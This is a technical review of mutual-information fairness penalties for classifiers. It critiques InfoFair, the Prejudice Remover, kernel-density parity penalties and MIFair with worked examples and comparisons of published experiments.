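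Zamani and colleagues propose a constraint that would rule this out. For each output separately, they limit the chi-square divergence between the attribute's distribution among people who receive that output and its distribution in the whole population. In this example, everyone accepted is a man, so the divergence for acceptance is 1, the highest possible value for two equal groups. For rejection it is about 0.0001. The average over all applicants would be only about 0.01, because the model accepts 1% of them.

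The constraint does much less for rare subgroups. In the example with the 1% subgroup, the divergence is only 0.0064 among the people the model accepts. The chi-square formula still weights each subgroup by its share of the population, so a limit on every output is very different from a limit on every subgroup.

### Equal selection, unequal errors

Suppose there is no information about the attribute at all. Two groups have 100 applicants each, with 60 qualified people in Group 1 and 30 in Group 2. An employer wants to fill 90 places, can tell exactly who is qualified, and selects 45% of each group. The best possible selection takes as many qualified people as the two quotas permit:

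| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Selected applicants | 45 of 100 (45%) | 45 of 100 (45%) |
| Selected among the qualified | 45 of 60 (75%) | 30 of 30 (100%) |
| Selected among the unqualified | 0 of 40 (0%) | 15 of 70 (21%) |
| Qualified among the selected | 45 of 45 (100%) | 30 of 45 (67%) |

The true positive rates differ by 25 points even though the employer makes no mistakes about anyone's qualifications. The employer could equalize them at 75% by rejecting some qualified people in Group 2 and selecting more unqualified ones. That would satisfy equal opportunity, but it would make the selection worse and increase the difference in false positive rates.

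*A Unified View of Group Fairness Tradeoffs Using Partial Information Decomposition* gives a more extreme example. The groups are equal in size and equally qualified on average. The model accepts all qualified members of the privileged group, all unqualified members of the other group, and no one else. Both groups have the same acceptance rate, so I(Ŷ; A) = 0. But the prediction and the true label together determine the group, so I(Ŷ; A | Y) reaches its maximum of 0.693 nats.

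Gupta and colleagues respond to the complaint that parity lets a decision-maker select carefully from one group and at random from the other. They argue that if the representation contains little information about the group, no method can determine a person's group, so no method can apply different criteria to each group. The argument does rule out an employer who looks up the group in the representation and lowers the standard for that group.

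The same unfair outcome can still arise from a single criterion. Suppose half of each group passes a test. In Group 1, exactly the qualified people pass, but in Group 2 passing is random. The test result contains no information about the group, yet an employer who accepts everyone who passes will select qualified people from Group 1 and random people from Group 2.

### Conditioning on the true label

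The standard remedy for unequal error rates is to limit I(Ŷ; A | Y) instead of I(Ŷ; A). Lowy et al. and Monnier et al. both provide versions that do this. For the 45% selection above, I(Ŷ; A | Y) is 0.071 nats, so the penalty would detect the problem. Reducing I(Ŷ; A | Y) to zero would allow the employer to select all 90 qualified applicants, but the parity gap would then be 30 points.

The conditional version has weaker bounds, because each one concerns only the part of a subgroup with a given label. A subgroup's true positive rate can differ from the overall true positive rate by as much as √(I(Ŷ; A | Y)/(2m)), where m is the share of the population that belongs to the subgroup and is qualified. If a subgroup makes up 10% of the population and a quarter of its members are qualified, m is 2.5%. At 0.005 nats of conditional information, the limit on this gap is 32 points, twice the 16-point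 limit on the gap in acceptance rates for the same amount of unconditional information. In Monnier and colleagues' experiments, the penalty for equal opportunity worked less well for non-white subgroups than the other penalties did because it had less data to work with. It uses only people with a positive label, who make up about a quarter of the Adult dataset.

*Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* (2019) considers equalized odds, the conditional criterion, counterproductive in most scenarios of interest. It argues that parity has clear uses, for instance when society wants to intervene in favour of a particular group.

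In practice the two criteria often improve together. Hertweck and Räz trained models on three standard datasets and found that a penalty on I(Ŷ; A) also tended to reduce I(Ŷ; A | Y), and vice versa. Part of such an improvement may come from lost accuracy, since both quantities are zero for a prediction that ignores its input. By contrast, when Monnier and colleagues penalised differences in overall accuracy between subgroups, the gaps in accuracy fell to about zero, but the parity gaps shrank only slightly and the gaps in true positive rates grew substantially.

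### Calibration

A score is calibrated within groups if it matches the actual probability in each group, so that 70% of the people who score 0.7 are qualified, whichever group they belong to. A yes-or-no decision meets the equivalent condition if the proportion of selected people who are qualified is the same in every group, and so is the proportion of rejected people who are qualified. In the 45% selection, everyone selected from Group 1 is qualified, but only two thirds of those selected from Group 2 are. An employer who knew this would have reason to trust the decision less for Group 2.

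An identity in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts* (2021) explains why parity makes this unavoidable. Expanding the information that Y and Ŷ jointly carry about A in two different orders gives

I(Ŷ; A | Y) + I(Y; A) = I(Y; A | Ŷ) + I(Ŷ; A)

For the 45% selection, this is 0.071 + 0.046 = 0.117 + 0. The term I(Y; A) depends only on how qualifications differ between the groups, so the choice of model cannot change it. The term I(Y; A | Ŷ) measures how far the predictions are from meeting the calibration-type condition. Under parity the last term is zero, so I(Y; A | Ŷ) must be at least as large as I(Y; A).

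No change to the training method can remove this conflict, so someone has to choose. An employer could keep a calibrated score and produce parity in decisions by applying a different cut-off to each group, but the score would still contain information about the group.

Hertweck and Räz describe a dispute in which the two sides chose different fairness criteria. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a defendant will be rearrested, of racial bias. ProPublica found that scores differed by race among defendants with the same later record. The developer replied that the scores were equally accurate for Black and white defendants. Later work showed that both claims were correct and that a tool can satisfy both criteria only in unusual circumstances.

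Hertweck and Räz also warn that a better result on any of these measures does not mean that the predictions are fair, or even fairer. For example, a risk tool for bail decisions could satisfy parity and still seem unjust to someone who opposes cash bail.

### Predictions that ignore the person

The easiest way to reach zero information is to reject everyone. The prediction is then constant, so it carries no information about any attribute, whether or not the true label is known. Predicting by coin toss has the same property, which is why *Dr. FERMI* (2023) uses a random predictor to prove that some setting of the model always brings the dependence on the attribute to zero.

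Training methods guard against this by also penalising prediction errors, but a strong enough fairness penalty can outweigh the penalty on errors. Accuracy alone may not reveal that this has happened. In the Adult dataset, low-income labels outnumber high-income ones by about three to one, so a model that predicts a low income for everyone is right about 75% of the time. Monnier and colleagues include this trivial prediction as a baseline, which makes it easy to spot a model that has collapsed to it.

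The experiments in *A Unified View of Group Fairness Tradeoffs Using Partial Information Decomposition* show why such a baseline is needed. Each model was trained on Adult, with sex as the sensitive attribute and one of seven combinations of fairness penalties. With three of the combinations, I(Ŷ; A) and I(Ŷ; A | Y) were both 0.000 bits, and I(Y; A | Ŷ) equalled I(Y; A), 0.037 bits (0.026 nats). The paper presents this as evidence of an unavoidable trade-off between the criteria. A constant prediction would give the same three figures, and the results table does not report accuracy, which could distinguish the two explanations.

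### Similar people

Individual fairness means that a model treats similar people similarly, which group rates alone cannot establish. An employer could satisfy parity exactly by selecting 45% of each group by lottery, or alphabetically by surname, but two equally good candidates from the same group might then receive opposite decisions.

Parity can require treating similar people differently. In the 45% selection, a qualified applicant from Group 2 is certain to be selected, while an equally qualified applicant from Group 1 has a 75% chance. If qualification is the only similarity that matters, treating similar people alike means equalizing the true and false positive rates. The conditional penalty then helps on average, but it compares groups and does not guarantee that any two similar individuals are treated alike.

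Dividing the population into ever smaller subgroups does not produce a guarantee for individuals either. In a population of n people, a subgroup of one has a share of 1/n, and the bound on its deviation reaches 100 percentage points once the information is 2/n nats, or 0.0002 nats for 10,000 people. A guarantee for individuals requires a separate criterion that defines who counts as similar, and Molina and Loiseau note that their techniques for groups don't carry over to it.

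### Attributes outside the joint attribute

A limit on the joint information covers every combination of the attributes it includes, but not the attributes it omits. A model whose predictions are independent of sex and race may still reject every applicant over 50. By the chain rule, the information about all the attributes is the information about the included ones plus whatever the omitted one adds. Training limits only the first part. The second can be as large as the entropy of the omitted attribute given the included ones, or the entropy of the prediction if that is smaller. The limit therefore protects the omitted attribute only if the included ones almost determine it. Sex and race usually reveal little about age, so limiting the information about them gives older applicants hardly any protection.

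Including the missing attribute requires data that an employer may not have or may not be allowed to collect. It also weakens the guarantee for each subgroup. For example, if a new yes-or-no attribute splits every subgroup evenly, it halves all the shares and raises the bound on each deviation by a factor of √2. To keep the same guarantee, the employer would have to halve the information limit.

### A changed population

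Mutual information depends on the population as well as the model, so its value can change even if the model does not. In the rare-subgroup example, the model accepted 10% of a subgroup that made up 1% of the population. If the subgroup grows to 50% and both acceptance rates stay the same, 40 points apart, the information rises from 0.00365 to 0.102 nats, 28 times as much. Molina and Loiseau defend a criterion that gives little weight to people a company almost never deals with, and they add that the company's decisions should adapt if its clientele changes.

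Exact parity remains when only the sizes of the subgroups change, because their rates are still equal. A change within a subgroup may end it. Suppose an employer accepts everyone who scores above 60 on a test, and the scores have the same distribution among men and women. If more men than women later take a preparatory course that raises their scores, the acceptance rates will diverge, although the rule has not changed.

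*Dr. FERMI* addresses this problem with distributionally robust training, which prepares a model for the worst case among all populations within a chosen distance of the training data. This protects only against changes within that distance, which the developer has to choose before knowing how the population will change. A larger distance covers more possible changes but restricts the model more, and may reduce accuracy if the population stays much as it was. Either way, the developer still needs to measure acceptance rates again after deployment.

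## InfoFair: training predictions that do not reveal the joint attribute

InfoFair trains a model to predict well while keeping the mutual information between its output and the joint attribute low. Kang, Xie and colleagues first presented the method as *MULTIFAIR* (2021) and renamed it InfoFair for the final version. *MultiFair* (Park, 2025) describes a different method, which mixes training examples from different subgroups.

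### The objective

Let A be the joint attribute and Z the model's output. InfoFair minimises

J = E[ℓ] + α · I(Z; A)

where E is the average over the people in the training data and ℓ is the task loss. For classification, ℓ is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The weight α determines how much extra loss the developer accepts in return for less information. Kang and colleagues set α to 0.1, so removing 0.01 nats is worthwhile if it raises the average loss by less than 0.001.

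I(Z; A) is hard to compute because the formula requires p(a | z), the probability of each subgroup given the output, and a neural network's output usually takes too many values to tabulate. Estimators such as MINE train a second network to raise a lower bound on I(Z; A) until the bound is tight. Kang and colleagues find it awkward to maximise a lower bound on something they want to minimise. They add that the estimator needs thorough training in every epoch (pass through the data), and that poor starting values can ruin the estimate.

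### The identity behind the method

InfoFair instead introduces an adversary, a model q(a | z) that guesses the subgroup from the output. The derivation starts from the definition of mutual information:

I(Z; A) = H(A) − H(A | Z) = H(A) + E[ln p(a | z)]

Any logarithm ln p can be written as ln q + ln(p/q), which gives

I(Z; A) = H(A) + E[ln q(a | z)] + E[ln (p(a | z) / q(a | z))]

This holds for any adversary that never gives zero probability to a subgroup that occurs. The first term depends only on the population, so training can ignore it. The second is the adversary's average log-likelihood, which rises as its predictions improve. The third corrects for the adversary's errors. Kang and colleagues write its ratio as p(z, a) / [p(z) q(a | z)], which simplifies to p(a | z) / q(a | z).

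For each output z, the average of ln(p/q) over the subgroups is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the adversary's. The correction is therefore an average of divergences. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the adversary's probabilities are right for every output that occurs. Dropping it leaves a lower bound:

I(Z; A) ≥ H(A) + E[ln q(a | z)]

Model O, which invited 56% of men and 44% of women, shows how the terms trade off. In its pool, 56% of the invited are men and 56% of the rejected are women. The adversary sees a decision and gives the likelier sex one of three probabilities:

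| Adversary's probability for the likelier sex | Lower bound (nats) | Correction (nats) | Sum (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.0072 | 0.0072 |
| 56% (correct) | 0.0072 | 0 | 0.0072 |
| 80% | −0.1400 | 0.1472 | 0.0072 |

Without the correction, the objective becomes that of adversarial debiasing. The model lowers the task loss plus α · E[ln q], while the adversary tries to raise E[ln q]. Kang and colleagues likewise note that removing the module that estimates the correction and merging two others turns InfoFair's architecture into that of adversarial debiasing.

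In adversarial debiasing, a poor adversary makes the model look fairer than it is. With the overconfident adversary in the table, the estimated information is −0.14 nats, which is impossible. Kang and colleagues argue in their slides that adversarial training works only if q equals p, and that InfoFair's correction removes this requirement. But the correction contains the unknown p(a | z), so InfoFair has to estimate that too.

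### Four modules

InfoFair has four parts, which train together:

1. The feature extractor turns a person's data into a list of numbers. For two of the three datasets in the experiments it is a single network layer with 32 units, and for the third it has two such layers.
2. The target predictor uses these numbers to predict the label.
3. The sensitive feature predictor is the adversary. It uses the same numbers to guess the subgroup.
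4. The density ratio estimator estimates the correction.

The data about each person can include the sensitive attributes themselves, as it did in the experiments. A model trained on such data still needs a person's sex and race to make predictions after training.

InfoFair's adversary has to predict several attributes at once. Kang and colleagues map them to a single label, so that "female" and "Black" become the subgroup "Black woman", because predicting several labels together is harder. The single label also lets the adversary detect dependence that separate adversaries would miss. In the checkerboard with rates of 60% and 40%, one adversary for sex and another for race could do no better than chance. Multiplying their predicted probabilities gives every subgroup 1/4 after any decision, so the lower bound is zero. An adversary that predicts the single label can recover all 0.020 nats.

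To estimate the correction, InfoFair also draws a subgroup at random from the adversary's probabilities. An ordinary random draw has no useful gradient, because a small change in the probabilities either leaves the result as it was or switches it to another subgroup. InfoFair therefore uses Gumbel-Softmax, a smooth approximation to a draw:

sᵢ = exp[(ln qᵢ + gᵢ)/τ] / Σⱼ exp[(ln qⱼ + gⱼ)/τ]

In this formula, qᵢ is the adversary's probability for subgroup i, gᵢ is random noise from the Gumbel distribution, and τ is the temperature. Picking the subgroup with the largest ln qᵢ + gᵢ would sample exactly from q. The formula instead produces a blend of subgroups that approaches that single pick as τ falls. With probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and noise values of 0.2 and 0.5, the first subgroup's share of the blend is 0.63 at τ = 1, 0.75 at τ = 0.5 and 0.996 at τ = 0.1. Kang and colleagues start at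 τ = 1 and halve it every 50 epochs, but training stops after at most 100 epochs, so the generated subgroups remain noticeably blended for nearly the whole run.

### Predictions or features?

Kang and colleagues use one symbol for both the model's predictions and its features. In the task loss, it stands for the probabilities the model assigns to each label. In the architecture, it stands for the feature extractor's output, which the adversary takes as input. The implemented penalty therefore applies to the features.

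Limiting the information that the features Z carry about A also limits the information that the prediction Ŷ carries about A. The target predictor takes only Z as input, so Ŷ adds no information about A once Z is known. By the chain rule, I(Ŷ; A) is therefore at most I(Z; A).

The penalty can also be much stricter than parity requires. Suppose one feature records a person's sex and the target predictor ignores it. The predictions could satisfy parity exactly, but in an evenly split population the features would still carry 0.693 nats of information about sex.

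The strength of α = 0.1 depends on whether the penalty applies to decisions or features. Model O's decisions carry 0.0072 nats of information about sex, so a penalty on decisions would add only 0.0007 to the loss, too little to justify even a tiny loss of accuracy to close the model's 12-point gap. A penalty on features that fully record sex would add 0.069, almost a hundred times as much.

### What a linear correction can represent

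The density ratio estimator turns the correction into a classification problem. For each person, it pairs the model's output with the person's actual subgroup (a real pair) and with a subgroup drawn from the adversary (a generated pair). A classifier then estimates the probability c that a pair is real. With equal numbers of real and generated pairs, ln[c/(1 − c)] equals the log ratio in the identity. If the adversary is accurate, the two kinds of pairs look alike and the log ratio is zero.

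InfoFair uses logistic regression as the classifier, so the estimated log ratio is linear:

ln (p(a | z) / q(a | z)) ≈ w₁ · z + w₂ · a

where w₁ and w₂ are learned weights and a lists the subgroups, with a 1 for the person's own and 0 for the rest. The formula contains no product of z and a. Changing the subgroup from women to men changes the estimate by the same amount whatever the model's output, so the estimator cannot represent any interaction between output and attribute.

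Mutual information measures that interaction. When Model O is paired with an adversary that always guesses 50:50, the true log ratio is 0.113 for invited men and rejected women, and −0.128 for invited women and rejected men. Half of the real pairs involve men and half involve an invitation, and the same is true of the generated pairs, so a logistic regression without product terms cannot distinguish real pairs from generated ones. It sets its weights to zero and estimates a correction of zero. The true correction is 0.0072 nats, which is the entire mutual information.

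A linear estimator can correct only one kind of error by the adversary, a wrong overall subgroup frequency. For example, if the adversary guesses "man" with 80% probability for everyone in an evenly split pool, the generated pairs contain too many men, and w₂ can adjust for that. But the population's shares are easy to learn, so this correction is seldom needed. It is harder for the adversary to learn how the subgroup varies with the output, and the linear estimator cannot compensate if the adversary fails to do so. If the adversary succeeds, little remains to correct and InfoFair behaves much like adversarial debiasing. Adding products of outputs and subgroups to the regression, or using a neural network as the classifier, would remove the limitation.

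InfoFair's final objective also departs from the identity by averaging the log ratio over both real and generated pairs, whereas the identity uses real pairs only. Over the generated pairs, the average of the exact log ratio is minus a divergence, which is negative or zero, so including them can only lower the correction. For the overconfident adversary in the table, the average is 0.147 over the real pairs and −0.128 over the generated pairs. The mean of the two is 0.010, which makes the estimate of the information −0.130 nats instead of 0.0072, even with a perfect density ratio estimator.

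### Who minimises and who maximises

InfoFair's slides describe a single minimisation of J over the model's parameters and the weights w₁ and w₂, whereas in adversarial debiasing the predictor and the adversary have opposite aims. In the pseudocode of the *MULTIFAIR* version, one optimiser updates every learnable parameter, including the adversary's, to lower J.

If the correction were exact, this would not affect J, because a worse adversary would lower E[ln q] and raise the correction by the same amount. With an estimated correction, making the adversary's predictions worse can by itself lower J. The weights also leave J with no minimum. Every person belongs to exactly one subgroup, and the shares in a generated blend add up to 1, so subtracting 1 from every entry of w₂ lowers J by α without changing any prediction, and repeating this lowers J without limit.

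A consistent procedure would give the modules different objectives. The adversary would maximise its log-likelihood, the density ratio estimator would minimise its error in distinguishing real pairs from generated ones, and only the feature extractor and target predictor would minimise J. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, and early stopping would have kept the numbers finite. But the penalty would then have been only loosely related to mutual information, and only the experimental results would support InfoFair.

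### The experiments

Kang and colleagues tested InfoFair on three datasets, training on 80% of each and testing on the rest. COMPAS has 6,172 criminal defendants, and the task is to predict who will reoffend within two years. Adult, the income dataset, has 45,222 people after cleaning. Dutch Census has 60,420 people, and the task is to predict whether someone has a prestigious occupation. The sensitive attributes were sex and race for COMPAS and Adult, and sex and marital status for Dutch Census. They ran the training from five random starting points.

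The fairness score, average imparity, is the absolute difference in how often the model predicts a given class for two subgroups, averaged over all pairs of subgroups and all classes. Kang and colleagues report that, on the joint attribute, InfoFair reduced this score from that of an unconstrained model by 1.35% on COMPAS, 1.53% on Adult and 25.65% on Dutch Census. These are relative reductions, so if the average gap had been 20 percentage points, a 1.35% reduction would have lowered it by about a quarter of a point.

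The final version compares InfoFair with seven other methods. Disparate Impact shifts the input data towards an unbiased distribution. GerryFair trains a model against an auditor that looks for unfairly treated subgroups. Learning Fair Representations (LFR) replaces each person's data with fair prototypes. The others are adversarial debiasing, MinDiff, FCFC and GDP. LFR and MinDiff have Dutch Census results for sex only. The remaining methods scored as follows on that dataset, with a separately trained model for each choice of attributes:

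| Method | Imparity, sex | Imparity, marital status | Imparity, joint | Micro F1, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.119 | 0.079 | 0.172 | 0.832 |
| InfoFair | 0.068 | 0.077 | 0.128 | 0.819 |
| GerryFair | 0.078 | 0.070 | 0.125 | 0.826 |
| Disparate Impact | 0.104 | 0.080 | 0.127 | 0.814 |
| GDP | 0.097 | 0.086 | 0.131 | 0.827 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.521 |
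| FCFC | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.479 |

Micro F1 equals accuracy when each person has a single label. Adversarial debiasing, FCFC and LFR reached zero imparity by predicting the same class for everyone. Kang and colleagues report this and do not count these results as successes.

InfoFair did best on sex, where it cut imparity by 43%, but it cut imparity by only 2% on marital status. On the joint attribute, which InfoFair was designed for, GerryFair had both lower imparity and higher accuracy. Disparate Impact also had slightly lower imparity than InfoFair, but lower accuracy. Kang and colleagues ran Disparate Impact at a mild setting, matching its strength to α = 0.1, which gives the unbiased distribution only about 9% of the weight. They ran GerryFair with its default settings. Because each method was compared at a single setting and might do better with a different fairness weight, the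 results cannot establish which offers the best trade-off between fairness and accuracy.

Kang and colleagues' main argument for InfoFair is that it consistently reduced imparity in every setting, while competing methods sometimes increased it. The results in the *MULTIFAIR* version support this to some extent. InfoFair lowered imparity in all nine combinations of dataset and attribute, while GerryFair raised it in four, including an 82% increase for race on Adult.

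The two versions disagree considerably about the size of the effect, however:

| Reduction in imparity on the joint attribute | *MULTIFAIR* version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 4.33% | 1.35% |
| Adult | 6.80% | 1.53% |
| Dutch Census | 18.13% | 25.65% |

On COMPAS and Adult, the change between versions is larger than the effect in the final version. The results tables do not report the spread across the five starting points, so it is hard to tell whether reductions of 1.35% and 1.53% are more than noise.

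### The ablation

To find out which parts of the objective matter, Kang and colleagues tested one variant without the correction and another without the adversary's log-likelihood, keeping the task loss in both. The full objective reduced bias more than either variant in most cases, which they take as evidence that the identity models the dependence better.

This result is surprising because the correction cannot represent the dependence between output and attribute. It also fits poorly with the main results. Kang and colleagues describe InfoFair without the correction as adversarial debiasing, yet their adversarial baseline removed all imparity by collapsing to one class. If the uncorrected variant had trained in the same way, the full objective could not have reduced imparity further. The variant and the baseline must therefore differ in some respect, perhaps in whether the adversary is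 trained to predict the attribute well or badly. The correction may have helped by changing how training proceeds, but the ablation does not show that it made the estimate of mutual information more accurate.

### A penalty and a score that weight people differently

Mutual information weights each subgroup by its share of the population, whereas average imparity gives every pair of subgroups the same weight. A model can improve on one and get worse on the other. Suppose two large groups each make up 49.5% of the population and a small one makes up 1%:

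| | First large group | Second large group | Small group | Information (nats) | Average imparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56% | 44% | 50% | 0.0071 | 8 points |
| After training | 52% | 48% | 20% | 0.0027 | 21 points |

Training removes more than 60% of the information, and imparity more than doubles.

COMPAS has this kind of imbalance. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) counts 3,175 Black and 2,103 white defendants among the 6,172, which leaves 894 in the other four race categories. If Kang and colleagues kept all six categories, race and sex form 12 subgroups and 66 pairs. Only 6 of these pairs compare subgroups of Black and white men and women. The other 60 involve at least one of the eight remaining subgroups, which together contain 14% of the defendants. A fifth of the data would include about 180 of these people, or 22 per subgroup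 on average, and a rate near 50% estimated from 22 people has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. Sampling noise, which no training method can remove, could therefore account for much of the imparity on COMPAS.

The absolute figures for Dutch Census are also puzzling. According to the same survey, 62.6% of the men and 32.7% of the women in the data have a prestigious occupation, a gap of 30 points. The unconstrained model is 83% accurate, but the gap in its predictions is only 12 points. At that accuracy, the gap could be so small only if more than three quarters of the model's errors narrowed it, which would be odd for a model that had sex as an input and no fairness penalty. The software may have averaged over more terms than the stated definition includes. If that shrank every score by the same factor, the percentage reductions would still be correct.

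### A suspiciously easy prediction

On COMPAS, the unconstrained model reached an F1 score of 0.972, but other work on similar data has found reoffending much harder to predict. In *Approximating Discrimination Within Models When Faced With Several Non-Binary Sensitive Attributes* (Bian, Luo and Xu, 2024), a model trained on 6,167 people from ProPublica's data, using 10 attributes, was right about 70% of the time.

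A likely explanation is that the inputs in Kang and colleagues' experiment contained the outcome. They started from 52 attributes and removed duplicates and anything related to dates, case numbers and descriptions of charges. *Bachelors thesis analyses* (Laine) lists the columns of ProPublica's file. One of them, "is_recid", records whether the person reoffended at any time, and another gives the severity of the new charge. Neither clearly falls under the exclusions. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that 220 of 7,214 people had reoffended according to "is_recid" but not within two years. A model that copied this column would therefore predict reoffending within two years correctly for 97.0% of the 7,214 people, very close to 0.972. This is an inference from the published descriptions, and the code that prepared the data could confirm or refute it.

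If the model could read the outcome from its inputs, the COMPAS experiment did not test a realistic risk tool. Such a model predicts reoffending almost perfectly, so the gaps between subgroups in its predictions nearly match the gaps in the recorded outcomes. It can narrow them only by getting more predictions wrong. In the *MULTIFAIR* version, reducing joint imparity by 4.33% lowered the F1 score from 0.974 to 0.937. An ordinary risk model, which is wrong about 30% of the time, might reduce its gaps with a smaller drop in performance.

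## Other penalties on dependence: counts, kernels and correlations

InfoFair penalises dependence between features and the joint attribute. It needs an adversary because the features have too many possible values to count. A yes-or-no prediction has only two values, so a training method can estimate its mutual information with the joint attribute directly from frequencies. Other methods keep the adversary, smooth the frequencies, or replace mutual information with a quantity that is easier to minimise.

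### The Prejudice Remover

The count-based approach goes back to Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2012), in *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer*. They call I(Ŷ; A) the prejudice index and add it to the loss of a logistic regression. If p(y | xᵢ, aᵢ) is the model's probability that person i, with features xᵢ and sensitive attribute aᵢ, has label y, the penalty is

R = Σᵢ Σ_y p(y | xᵢ, aᵢ) ln [p̂(y | aᵢ) / p̂(y)]

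where p̂(y | a) is the average of these probabilities within group a and p̂(y) is the average over everyone. The sum equals the number of people times the estimated mutual information. Training minimises the ordinary loss plus ηR, where η is the fairness weight.

Kamishima and colleagues tested the method on 16,281 records from Adult, with sex as the sensitive attribute. They compared it with an earlier method by Calders and Verwer, which fits a simple probability model to each sex and then adjusts the frequencies of high and low incomes until the parity gap closes. Normalised information here means I(Ŷ; A) divided by √(H(Ŷ)H(A)):

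| Method | Accuracy | Parity gap | Normalised information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 85.1% | 18.9 points | 0.052 |
| Prejudice Remover, η = 5 | 84.2% | 14.3 points | 0.042 |
| Prejudice Remover, η = 15 | 80.1% | 5.0 points | 0.024 |
| Prejudice Remover, η = 30 | 76.9% | 1.0 point | 0.017 |
| Calders and Verwer | 81.3% | −0.2 points | 0.000004 |

The older method closed the gap and lost much less accuracy. At η = 30 the Prejudice Remover was little more accurate than predicting a low income for everyone, which would be right about 76% of the time. Its normalised information is surprisingly high for a gap of one point. Women make up about a third of the data, so the figures fit a model that predicts a high income for about 1% of the men and almost none of the women.

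Kamishima and colleagues argue that their method has a different advantage in that it tends to ignore features that depend on the sensitive attribute. Their evidence is a synthetic test with two features, a random number ε and a second feature equal to ε + 1 in one group and ε − 1 in the other. But the learned weights don't support this claim. Under a strong penalty, the score in the second group is 55.3ε − 53.0(ε − 1) − 53.6, or about 2.3ε − 0.6, and in the first group it is about 2.0ε − 0.5. The model gives the second feature almost as much weight as the first, with the opposite sign, and uses a different constant in each group to cancel the shift, so it needs to know each person's group when it makes a prediction.

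The original method has a separate set of weights for every value of the sensitive attribute, so it is a poor fit for a joint attribute with many values. Kamishima and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot directly handle a continuous attribute or a combination of attributes with many values, and that training can get stuck in local minima. The version in AIF360, a fairness toolkit, accepts the name of one protected attribute.

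### An adversary or a smoothed threshold

Jaewoong Cho, Gyeongjo Hwang and Changho Suh published two methods in 2020. The first penalises mutual information and obtains it from an adversary q that guesses the attribute from the prediction:

I(Ŷ; A) = H(A) + max over q of E[ln q(A | Ŷ)]

This is the identity behind InfoFair with the correction set to zero, its value for the best possible adversary. Monnier and colleagues note that the method covers only statistical parity and equalized odds, and that its experiments did not test combinations of attributes. The formula allows any number of groups and classes, but Lowy and colleagues point out that there is no proof that training converges when each step uses only a small batch of data.

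The second method drops both the adversary and mutual information. Cho, Hwang and Suh (2020), in *A Fair Classifier Using Kernel Density Estimation*, penalise the gaps in rates themselves:

DDP = Σₐ |P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) − P(Ŷ = 1)|

A decision rate has no useful gradient, because a small change in a score usually leaves the decision unchanged. The method therefore replaces the sharp threshold τ with a smooth curve. With sᵢ as the score of person i and nₐ as the number of people in group a, it estimates

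P̂(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = (1/nₐ) Σ Q((τ − sᵢ)/h)

where the sum runs over the members of the group, Q is the upper tail of the normal distribution and h is the bandwidth, which sets the amount of smoothing. With a threshold of 0.5 and h = 0.1, a score of 0.55 counts as 0.69 of an acceptance. With h = 0.01 it counts as almost exactly one. A second approximation, the Huber loss, rounds off the corner of the absolute value at zero.

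The kernel method can detect a gap that the Prejudice Remover misses. Suppose a model gives every man a score of 0.51 and every woman a score of 0.49, and the groups are of equal size. The Prejudice Remover averages the scores and gives 0.0002 nats of information, but a threshold of 0.5 accepts all the men and none of the women. With a bandwidth of h = 0.01, the kernel method estimates acceptance rates of 84% and 16%. With h = 0.1, the estimates are only 54% and 46%, so the choice of bandwidth can matter a great deal. Cho and colleagues consider a rough choice sufficient, but the scores in their demonstration were spread much more widely around the threshold.

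DDP also gives every subgroup the same weight. In the rare-subgroup example, where a 1% subgroup's acceptance rate is 40 points below everyone else's, mutual information is only 0.00365 nats, but DDP is 0.40, the same as for a 40-point gap between two halves of the population. However, the penalty depends heavily on rates estimated from very few people.

In experiments with four subgroups defined by sex and race (white or non-white), the kernel method had the best trade-off between accuracy and parity on COMPAS. On synthetic data, its results varied less between training runs than those of adversarial debiasing. Cho and colleagues developed the method for yes-or-no decisions and discrete attributes. They warn that kernel estimates need exponentially more data as the number of dimensions grows, although a single score has only one dimension.

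### MIFair: one penalty for several criteria

Monnier and colleagues extend the Prejudice Remover to other fairness criteria, several attributes and more than two classes. Like Kang and colleagues, they use the joint attribute. Their main idea is to separate the penalty from the outcome that it equalizes, which they call the benefit, B. The penalty is always I(A; B), and the developer chooses a fairness criterion by choosing B:

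| Criterion | Benefit B | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | The prediction Ŷ | I(A; Ŷ) |
| Equal opportunity | Ŷ among people with Y = 1 | I(A; Ŷ given Y = 1) |
| Predictive equality (equal false positive rates) | Ŷ among people with Y = 0 | I(A; Ŷ given Y = 0) |
| Equalized odds | Ŷ within each label | A weighted sum of the two penalties above |
| Equal accuracy | Whether Ŷ = Y | I(A; correctness) |

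With more than two classes, Ŷ takes more values and the formulas stay the same.

To estimate the penalty, MIFair treats the model's probabilities as fractional counts. In a batch of n people, the estimated share with attribute a and benefit b is

P̃(a, b) = (1/n) Σ p(Bᵢ = b), summed over the people with attribute a

Adding these shares over b gives P̃(a), adding them over a gives P̃(b), and all three go into the formula for mutual information. For example, if a batch has two men with acceptance probabilities of 0.7 and 0.5 and two women with 0.4 each, the average rates are 0.6 and 0.4 and the estimate is 0.020 nats. For equal accuracy, the calculation uses the probability the model gives to the correct label. It needs no second network, but each batch has to include enough people from every subgroup. Because it averages probabilities, it can, like the Prejudice Remover, miss differences in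 the final decisions when scores are close to the threshold.

Monnier and colleagues tested MIFair on Adult with the eight subgroups formed by sex, race and relationship status, which ranged from 2% to 48% of the data. They trained a small neural network on all 33,916 training records at once, so this experiment did not test the estimate from small batches. With a high enough fairness weight, the parity penalty brought the gaps between all pairs of subgroups within 20 percentage points. The gaps that were widest at first, between pairs that differed on all three attributes, shrank towards zero. Monnier and colleagues describe 20 points as a commonly accepted tolerance, but it is generous, since Model O, with its 12-point gap, would pass without correction.

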